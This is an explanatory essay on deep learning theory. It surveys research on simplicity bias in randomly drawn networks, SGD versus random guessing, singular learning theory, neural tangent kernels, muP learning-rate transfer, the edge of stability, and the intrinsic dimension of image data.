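In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked why some solutions have so much more volume than others. They drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and a binary output. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random weights produced them all equally often, 10 billion draws would almost certainly not give the same function twice.

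Some functions came up repeatedly. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because probabilities much below one in 10 billion can't be measured with 10 billion draws. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could considerably shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

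Their explanation uses a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description, and a and b are the same for every f. The bound makes complex functions rare, but it doesn't prove that any simple function is common, which is why the experiment was necessary. The bias also has to be strong, because there are exponentially more complex functions than simple ones. The same group returned to this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

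To apply the idea to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples roughly uniformly from the parameters that fit the data. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each function, they compared the probability that SGD finds it with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the fraction of random networks fitting the training data that compute that function. The two probabilities correlated well, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias. However, Peleg and Hein point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks.

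### Guessing the weights

A more direct test is to find the weights without using gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. They called this method "guess and check".

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. This network can classify every training image correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so bad solutions exist. Yet among networks with similar training losses, those with randomly guessed weights did about as well as those trained with SGD. They computed the losses after rescaling the weights, so that large weights alone could not lower the loss. When the losses were not matched, SGD did much better, because most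 guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein traced the close match partly to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies all its training images correctly, its loss is tiny and training practically stops, leaving some images very close to the decision boundary.

With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD starting from these larger weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The smaller weights didn't help guessing, because scaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every training image, and this improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

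Both explanations are partly right on this task. Random networks that fit 16 images have an average error of 17.2%, well below the about 50% expected from chance. Proper training cuts the average error to 3.7%, and the networks it finds are not typical of all those that fit the data.

### Small networks inside large ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a randomly chosen network that fits the data will generalise if a much smaller network, the "teacher", could have produced the labels.

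They illustrate the idea with strings of bits that describe functions. Suppose a computer reads each string only as far as the first END marker. If a function has a 50-bit description, marker included, then at least 2⁹⁵⁰ of the 1,000-bit strings describe it, because the last 950 bits can be anything. A random string of 50 bits or more therefore describes this function with probability at least 2⁻⁵⁰.

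In a neural network, surplus hidden units are like the unused bits. For example, a large network might have 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, with each weight taking one of four values, including zero. It reproduces a teacher with 10 hidden units if it copies the teacher's 1,000 incoming and 10 outgoing weights and its other 990 outgoing weights are zero. The remaining 99,000 incoming weights can have any values. Getting 2,000 of the 101,000 weights right is therefore enough, so a random network matches the teacher with probability p of at least 4⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

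The rest of the proof treats guess and check as a choice from a short list. On average, a network equivalent to the teacher turns up after 1/p guesses, and it fits the data, so the search stops by then if not before. The result is one of roughly 1/p networks drawn without reference to the data. A network with an error rate above ε classifies N independent examples correctly with probability less than e^(−εN). Applying the classical counting argument to this list, and allowing for the random length of the search, Buzaglo and colleagues show that an error below ε has probability at least 1 − δ once

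N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

In the example, the argument requires about 28,000 training examples when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It requires 1.4 million when applied to every setting of the large network's weights. With 50,000 examples, typically fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ of the networks that fit the data would have an error rate of 10% or more.

The gain is smaller for deeper networks, because each copied unit must also give zero weight to every surplus unit in the previous layer. The requirement is then roughly the geometric mean of the small and large networks' requirements. If each unit has its own multiplier, a single zero can switch it off, and the requirement falls close to the small network's.

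The result holds only if there is a small "teacher" network that labels the data perfectly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match real test errors on ImageNet. To match ResNet-18's test error of about 30%, it could have only about 241,000 parameters. Nobody has found a network of that size that labels ImageNet perfectly, and ResNet-18, which is far larger, still makes many errors.

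### Real-valued weights and wrong labels

When weights can be any real number, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume, so the counting argument fails. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. It gives the surplus units strongly negative biases, which keep their ReLU outputs at zero, and leaves their outgoing weights free. The resulting set of near-copies has positive volume, which the paper compares with the volume of networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

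The theorem concerns a ReLU network of width W and depth D. We draw its parameters uniformly from all those between −M and M that fit every one of n training labels to within τ. It assumes that

- the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and have bounded size,
- the labels are the exact values of some function f, and
- a network of smaller width w and depth d ≤ D, with parameters in the same range, stays within τ/2 of f on every possible input.

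Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which the random network differs from f by more than τ is less than

[C w W D L + ln(1/δ)] / n.

C depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs. For p inputs, each of size at most X, and τ at most 1, L is at most (d + 2) ln(16MwD(pX + 2)/τ). The bound grows in proportion to W, while the number of parameters grows as W².

The guarantee still requires a lot of data. Let w = 10, d = 3, D = 10 and M = 1, with 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of one in a million. Even if C were only 1, a network of width 1,000 would need about 13 million examples before the bound fell below 1, which is more than its 9 million parameters. At width 10,000 it would need about 130 million examples for 900 million parameters, so the guarantee covers overparameterised networks only at large widths.

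Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change up to m labels by bounded amounts after seeing the inputs, so the small network no longer fits the data. Their proof adds units to this network that produce a narrow spike at each input whose label changed, without affecting the output at the other training inputs. The error, still measured against the true function, is at most W(wD + m)/n, up to constants, logarithms and a factor for the small network's depth. This version needs extra width of about m/D, a larger range of weights, and inputs that aren't too close together.

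If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the network's error is provably at most of order Wε, where W is its width, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for a suitable amount of data and a depth that grows with that amount. For a network of width 100, the bound is informative only if well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

Neither theorem covers gradient descent. They show that an optimiser generalises badly only if it strongly favours a very small fraction of the networks that fit the data, but they don't show that SGD avoids that fraction.

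### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume more finely, by how fast it shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. If the loss is w², where w is the only parameter, it is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of length 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and is ten times as long. When the threshold drops to 0.00000001, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, a ratio of 100.

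In general, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the loss w², 1/4 for w⁴, and k/2 for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with k parameters. Neural networks often have smaller coefficients because some changes to the parameters hardly affect the output. For example, the network a × ReLU(b × x) has two parameters, but when a and b are positive, its output depends only on the product ab, so its coefficient near ab = 1 is 1/2 instead of 1.

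With n examples, the data can barely distinguish parameters whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n, and the volume of such parameters around a solution is about n^(−λ). The posterior probability near the solution is therefore roughly e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ), so the Bayesian posterior favours solutions with a low value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

A simpler solution can thus be favoured even if it fits the data less well. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 20, and another has zero loss and λ = 60. With 1,000 examples, their totals are about 148 and 414, which favours the simpler one. With 100,000, they are about 1,230 and 691, which favours the one that fits perfectly. The theory predicts a switch at around 43,000 examples, which a comparison limited to perfectly fitting networks would miss.

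*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on this basis that "overparameterised" networks aren't really overparameterised, and that broad basins are not the whole explanation. But the formula describes Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like such a sampler if its noise had the right strength, and if that strength were the same in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. In real networks, the noise varies with direction and position.

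### Telling the explanations apart

If the optimiser matters, then changing the way we train a fixed network should change its test accuracy, even when every version fits the training data perfectly. If volume alone matters, SGD should do no better than guessing, and a change to the network's design should affect both methods alike. Peleg and Hein's experiments on small image tasks support each explanation for different changes:

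| Change | Test accuracy with SGD | Test accuracy with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Rises | Stays the same |
| Wider layers | Rises | Changes little |
| More layers | Falls or stays the same | Falls |

The benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Wider networks trained with SGD kept their training examples further from the decision boundary, in line with the maximum-margin theorems, while the share of random networks that fitted the data did not change with width. The narrowest network did well when SGD had 400 training images, so it also has good weights, but SGD doesn't find them from only a few examples.

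The effect of depth fits the volume explanation. Random deep networks fitted the training images less often than shallow ones, and when they did fit, they generalised worse. But in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a neural network, random solutions provably generalise better as depth increases and worse as width increases.

Guessing becomes infeasible with more data. Even for 32 images in two classes, random labels would all be correct only about once in 4 billion tries. So nobody can repeat the comparison on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 to measure how much of a fully trained network's accuracy comes from its design and how much from SGD.

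## How much of the training process can be calculated?

Theorists can solve the equations of gradient descent for a few simplified networks and write down the whole path of the parameters. For networks closer to those in use, they can calculate only some properties of training, such as a limit it approaches as the network gets wider, or how sharply the loss can curve before the steps start to overshoot.

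### A network with two weights

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = abx, where a and b are the weights. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of 1, and let s be the average of the input times the correct output. Half the mean squared error is then ½(s − ab)² plus a constant, so training should bring the product ab to s. With very small steps, the weights follow

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab),

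where t is the step size times the number of steps. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² never changes, and weights that start equal stay equal. In that case the product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

A network with several inputs and outputs can learn several such components at once, each with its own strength s. This table shows how much of a strong and a weak component the network has learned if u starts at 0.001 for both:

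| Time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 1% | 43% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Strength 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% | 52% | 96% |

The network has learned half of the strong component by time 1.0 and half of the weak one by time 3.5. Each component changes little at first and then rises quickly, because u grows in proportion to its own size.

A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, can represent the same functions as the two-weight network but learns them differently. Its weight follows dw/dt = s − w, so starting from zero it reaches half its final value at time 0.69, whatever the strength s. The two-weight network learns the strong component first only because it multiplies its weights together.

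Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for whole matrices of weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated, a singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. If the starting weights are also suitably aligned, each pattern follows the equation for u independently, with its singular value as the strength s.

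Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with 1,000 features. It closely approximated the learning curves of a linear network that started from small random weights, even though the patterns then interfere with one another. It also approximated a network with an S-shaped nonlinear function reasonably well, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

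### The neural tangent kernel

The two-weight network is linear in its input but not in its weights. The neural tangent kernel comes from the opposite simplification, in which the output can depend on the input in a complicated way but is linear in the parameters. Let θ be the list of all parameters and θ₀ their starting values. For small changes,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where g(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each parameter at the start. Let eᵢ be the network's error on training example i, meaning its output minus the correct answer. Gradient descent on half the squared error moves the parameters in the direction −g(xᵢ)eᵢ, summed over the examples. The output at any input x therefore changes at the rate

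−Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much correcting the output at one input also changes the output at another.

On the training examples, the vector of errors e follows de/dt = −Ke, where K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of examples. The component of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), so it halves in 0.07 units of time when λ is 10 and in 6.9 units when λ is 0.1.

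The large eigenvalues usually belong to patterns that vary slowly with the input, so the network learns these first, a tendency called spectral bias. Ronen Basri and colleagues calculated the effect in 2019 for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are then waves, and the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles falls roughly as 1/k². A wave with ten times as many cycles therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), saw the faster learning of patterns with large eigenvalues as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the patterns with small eigenvalues, which may be mostly noise.

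If the kernel stays fixed, training amounts to kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Theorists can then also predict the expected test error from the kernel, the distribution of the inputs and the target function. Simon and colleagues show that these predictions closely match measured errors.

### Lazy training

The kernel stays fixed only if g(x) hardly changes during training. In the two-weight network, g(x) = (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. When the network learned the component of strength 4 from very small initial weights, a² + b² grew from 0.002 to 8, so a calculation using the initial kernel would have predicted the rest of training poorly.

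If a instead starts at 10 and b at 0, training ends at about a = 10.01 and b = 0.40, and a² + b² rises only from 100 to 100.3. The network learns half of a component by time 0.007 whether the component's strength is 4 or 1, so it no longer learns strong components first. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called such training "lazy" because the weights barely move. The opposite is called "rich" or feature-learning training.

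A network can also become lazy because it is very wide. Suppose n hidden units feed into the output through weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps the output at a moderate size before training. A gradient step changes each hidden unit in proportion to its output weight, so each unit changes by about 1/√n. The output multiplies each change by that same weight and adds up the results, so it changes by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 units, each moves by about 0.01 while the output moves by about 1.

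Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel of a network with a smooth nonlinear function stays constant throughout training. The kernel depends only on the network's depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights, not on their random values.

But a network in the lazy limit never learns features. Training leaves its hidden units' responses to each input as they were when the weights were random. Yang and Hu (2020) showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, in this limit, training a network on one task before moving it to another is no better than starting from random weights. They also used Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers. In the lazy limit, the numbers for US cities and states were practically random, while networks that learned features separated the two groups.

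### From infinite width to a better learning rate

Yang and Hu showed that whether an infinitely wide network trains lazily depends on how its starting weights and learning rates (the step sizes) change with the width n. Under any given rule, training changes the features by an amount proportional to n^(−r), for some exponent r. As the network gets wider, this change grows without limit if r is negative, shrinks to zero if r is positive, and stays about the same size if r = 0. They proved that every rule that keeps the network stable and lets it learn at all gives either lazy training (r > 0) or feature learning (r = 0), never both. The proof covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinear functions, for a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width.

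A linear network with n hidden units, f(x) = Σ vⱼuⱼx, shows why the usual settings fail in wide networks. The incoming weights uⱼ start with a typical size of 1 and the outgoing weights vⱼ with 1/√n. A step with learning rate η changes each vⱼ by ηcuⱼ, where c depends on the input and the error. These changes alone shift the output by ηcxΣuⱼ², or about ηcxn, so the same step in a network ten times as wide shifts the output about ten times as much and overshoots. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but each uⱼ then changes by only about 1/n^1.5, so the features of a wide network stay almost fixed.

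Giving the layers different learning rates fixes this. The outgoing weights start with size 1/n and have learning rate η/n, while the incoming weights have learning rate ηn. Each uⱼ then changes by about ηc, as does the output (for an input of size 1), whatever the width. Yang and Hu called the general version the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging as the width grows.

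The best value of η should then approach a fixed value as networks get wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

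Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They searched for good settings on a model of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and copied them to the large one without further tuning. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The table compares the large model's scores with those of a model of the same size trained with the original settings, and with the published scores of a GPT-3 about twice as large. LAMBADA and HellaSwag test whether a model can complete a passage, and their scores are percentages.

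| Measure | Settings from the small model | Original settings | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 81.3 |

μP can't take credit for the whole difference. The comparison model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision because its training had kept breaking down. Results for BERT, an older language model, point the same way. Settings from a 13-million-parameter model lowered the test loss of the 350-million-parameter version from 1.731 to 1.683, and training diverged when the team copied settings without μP.

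The theory covers changes in width. In experiments, learning rates also carry over to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, but the theory does not cover these cases. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, do not carry over reliably.

Even for width, the theory guarantees only that the best learning rate eventually settles as the network widens, not how quickly. Transfer is useful because the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the network's function does. If the small model already computed nearly the same function as the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the learning rate settles earlier. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network, which roughly determine the best settings, stabilise quickly as width grows.

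### The edge of stability

A learning rate can also be too large for the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature c, the loss near a minimum is about ½cz², where z is the distance from the minimum. The slope is cz, so a step with learning rate η takes z to (1 − ηc)z. The distance shrinks if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, which for positive c means

c < 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At 210, each step overshoots and increases the distance by 10%, so after 50 steps the parameters are about 117 times as far from the minimum as when they started. Since sharpness is the largest curvature, this calculation suggests that training will fail unless the sharpness stays below 2/η.

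Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose steadily to 200. The parameters then began to swing more and more widely, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss still fell overall after that, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above.

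The same thing happened with other architectures and tasks. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off near 300. The limit is higher with momentum, a common variant in which each step also carries over part of the previous one. If nine-tenths of the previous step carries over, the limit is 3.8/η, and the sharpness rose to that level too.

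Engineers can't avoid this by taking smaller steps. With nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit would have required a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training far too slow to be practical.

With small random batches, as in most real training, the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, though it still depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

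### Why training survives at the edge

The two-weight network shows how overshooting can make the loss flatter. Its minima all have ab = s, and the sharpness at each of them is a² + b², so the flattest minimum is again the one with equal weights. Infinitesimal steps never change a² − b², but for a step of size η the algebra gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²), where r = s − ab.

If the network keeps overshooting, r keeps changing sign but r² stays positive. Unless the swings are very large, each one therefore makes the two weights more equal and moves the network towards flatter minima. The swings die out only near a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η.

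Alex Damian and colleagues found in 2022 that something similar happens in general, which they called self-stabilisation. Suppose the parameters are a distance z from their average position, along the direction v in which the loss curves most. If L is the loss and S the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + zSv + ½z²∇S.

As the parameters swing back and forth, z changes sign and the middle term averages out. The last term remains because z² is always positive, so on average gradient descent also moves in the direction that lowers the sharpness. Wider swings push the sharpness down until it is below 2/η. The swings then shrink, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats.

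Cohen, Damian and others turned this into an equation for the averaged path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). At the edge, with a single unstable direction, it is

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S.

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings, and its value follows from the condition that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The equation accurately predicted the long-term path of real networks trained on all their data at once. It is less accurate at very large learning rates and may fail for ReLU networks. It explains what gradient descent does at the edge of stability, but solving it takes too much computation to predict how a network will train unless the network and dataset are small.

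In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. This doesn't explain why the sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. In the lazy limit it doesn't rise, because the curvature hardly changes.

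### Why doesn't training get stuck?

A network's loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor local minimum. The two-weight network has none. The slopes b(s − ab) and a(s − ab) are both zero only if ab = s, where the loss is as low as possible, or if a = b = 0. The second point is a saddle because, if s is positive, the loss falls when a and b move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions. Weights that start near the saddle take a long time to leave it, which explains the plateau at the start of training. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that linear networks with one hidden layer of any width also have saddles but no poor local minima.

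For very wide nonlinear networks, neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory explains why training can reduce the training error to zero. The training problem becomes convex in the lazy limit, because the squared error is convex in the network's outputs and the outputs are linear in the parameters. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents this as the basic idea of NTK theory. If all the kernel's eigenvalues on the training data are positive, the error on every training example shrinks to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for distinct inputs of equal length, provided the nonlinear function is not a polynomial.

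This proof works only because the features stay fixed. For infinitely wide one-hidden-layer networks that do learn features, Chizat and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that if the starting weights are suitable and training converges, it converges to the lowest possible loss. They didn't show how long this takes.

No comparable theorem covers a deep network of ordinary width that learns its own features. Unless P = NP, no such theorem can hold for every network and dataset, because Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three simple units is NP-complete in the worst case. An explanation for real networks must therefore rely on more specific properties, such as their surplus parameters or the structure of their data. It must also allow for large steps, since the usual convergence proofs assume steps small enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

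### The beginnings of a mechanics?

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the start of a "learning mechanics", a theory that would describe training the way physics describes motion. It would predict averages over many parameters and examples, as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking every molecule. They cite solvable networks, infinite limits, empirical regularities, the theory of learning rates, and the finding that networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations. This similarity matters because behaviour that doesn't depend on a network's details may well have a simple explanation.

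*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mainly explained facts people already knew, and that its only notable practical success is in choosing settings such as learning rates for larger models. According to the post, even μP could have come from trial and error or a simple toy model, and engineers who train large language models say the academic theory has not helped them. The post also objects that the field doesn't try to find out what algorithm a particular network has learned.

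Much of this work can fairly be criticized for explaining things after the fact. Engineers had already seen plateaus in training when Saxe and colleagues derived them, and Damian's explanation of the edge of stability came after Cohen's measurements. μP is an exception, because Yang and Hu derived it from the infinite-width limit in 2020, more than a year before the GPT-3 results came out. A toy model, the linear network with n hidden units, also gives the right scaling. Physicists use toy models in the same way, and the result was still a prediction about much larger networks.

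Practitioners give conflicting accounts of how useful μP is. Jamie Simon said on a podcast by the AI company Imbue, which supports his research, that developers used μP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling up models. However useful it is, μP is one success, and it concerns how to train a network rather than what the network will be able to do.

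A related complaint is that theorists have become less ambitious. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another LessWrong post, one reader compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when physicists understood the hydrogen atom and some limiting cases but couldn't explain everything about the sun. The post's author replied that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from, but that deep learning theory has nothing comparable. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning has worked well only recently, that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that theories of small parts of a system can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

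They also reply to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They write that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory humans can follow. Quick Paper Review finds this their weakest answer. The second claim is a forecast, which becomes less convincing as AI gets better at mathematics. The point about oversight would hold even if an AI found the theory, provided people could understand and check it.

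The most direct objection to these calculations is that the field needs a theory of data instead. A commenter on Quick Paper Review argued that if a sophisticated theory of learning still explains so little about the best language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer answered that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues say both theories are necessary and count the theory of data as part of their own programme.

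A theory of training and a theory of data can't replace each other, but the theory of data is much further behind. The solution of the two-weight network takes the strength s as given, and NTK theory requires the eigenvalues of the kernel on the actual inputs. Theorists can measure these quantities for a particular dataset, but they can't yet derive them from a general account of what photographs or English text are like.

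## What is it about real data that lets networks learn from it?

No learning method beats guessing on every possible dataset. David Wolpert made this precise in 1996 with the no-free-lunch theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem covers a finite set of inputs, each with a yes or no label. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling them, every learner's error rate on inputs outside the training data is exactly 50%.

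The proof works by counting. If each input is a set of answers to three yes/no questions, there are eight possible inputs. If the training data cover six of them, there are four ways to give the other two a yes/no label, and all four fit the training data equally well. Any prediction for an unseen input matches two of the four labellings. A preference for simple functions doesn't help on average across labellings, because it does badly on the complicated ones. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on properties shared by all the kinds of data it succeeds on.

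Networks may learn from real data partly because similar inputs have similar answers, but this is not enough, because the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, just as the size of a network can. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10^d points to cover a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which is 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Random examples do no better, because the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour among n examples shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In 50 dimensions, halving that distance takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many examples. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and theorists have proposed several kinds of structure that would let a network avoid it.

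### How many dimensions does a photograph have?

Almost all possible 784-pixel images look like static, so images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how its members vary locally. In a well-known set of 698 images of a sculpted face, each image has 4,096 pixels, but only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) change, so the set's intrinsic dimension should be 3.

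Distances between examples give an estimate. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d, so if doubling the radius raises the count from 10 to 80, the dimension is about 3. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a refined version to standard image sets. The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours:

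| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

They also tested whether the dimension affects learning. They made pictures of two dog breeds using an image generator with 128 input variables, and controlled the dimension by holding some of the variables fixed. A network needed more examples to tell the breeds apart when more variables were free. Resizing the images from 16 to 256 pixels across, which adds pixels but no new variation, made little difference. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions also mostly needed more examples, though CIFAR-10 was closer in difficulty to a set of photographed house numbers than the estimates implied.

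The estimates are unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods, whose estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7 for the face images and from 7.9 to 84.7 for the handwritten digit 1. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Near a real image, the model's corrections point back towards the data, so the method counts the directions missing from these corrections, which are the ones along which real images vary. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites diffusion-based estimates from 66 to 152 for individual MNIST digits, compared with 13 or 14 from nearest-neighbour methods. In its own experiments, evening out the contrast of ImageNet's koala photographs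 raised one estimate from 25 to 72.

Even the low values leave too many dimensions for the training data to cover. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 in 13 dimensions has 10¹³ points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Smoothness can help, because if the target has s bounded derivatives and the labels have no noise, the best guaranteed error falls roughly as n^(−s/d) for n training examples in d dimensions. In 30 dimensions, cutting the error tenfold takes 10³⁰ times as much data when s = 1, but only 100 times as much when s = 15. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, consider so many derivatives unrealistic. They add that fixed kernels can also exploit low dimension and smoothness, so neither explains why deep networks do better than kernels.

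### Locality, symmetry and power laws

Locality means that the answer depends on small neighbourhoods of the input. An arbitrary function of an image with 900 black or white pixels needs a table of 2⁹⁰⁰ entries, one for each possible image. If the image is divided into 100 patches of nine pixels and the answer is a sum of 100 functions, one for each patch, the tables have 100 × 2⁹ = 51,200 entries in total. If there is also symmetry, so that a pattern contributes the same amount to the answer wherever it appears, all the patches share one table of 512 entries. Convolutional networks build in both properties by applying the same small set of weights to every patch.

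There is good evidence that this suits photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks did far better on test images than fully connected ones of similar size. But a network doesn't have to start with these properties. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, which build in much less locality, match convolutional networks on images when the data, computing power and training methods are comparable.

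Neither property is enough on its own. A symmetry with G transformations lets each example stand in for at most G others. For shifts of a 32 × 32 image, this reduces the number of examples needed by at most a factor of about 1,000, which is small compared with an exponential. A sum over separate patches can't represent whether two distant parts of a picture, such as a pair of eyes, match.

Many kinds of data also follow power laws. In photographs, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², and the number of components with frequencies below f grows as f². The variance of the nth strongest component therefore falls roughly as 1/n. In a greyscale image with 50,176 pixels, the top 100 components carry about 45% of the variance, compared with 0.2% if all components were equally strong. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common word is also proportional to 1/n, so the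 100 most common words make up nearly half of a text with a vocabulary of 50,000.

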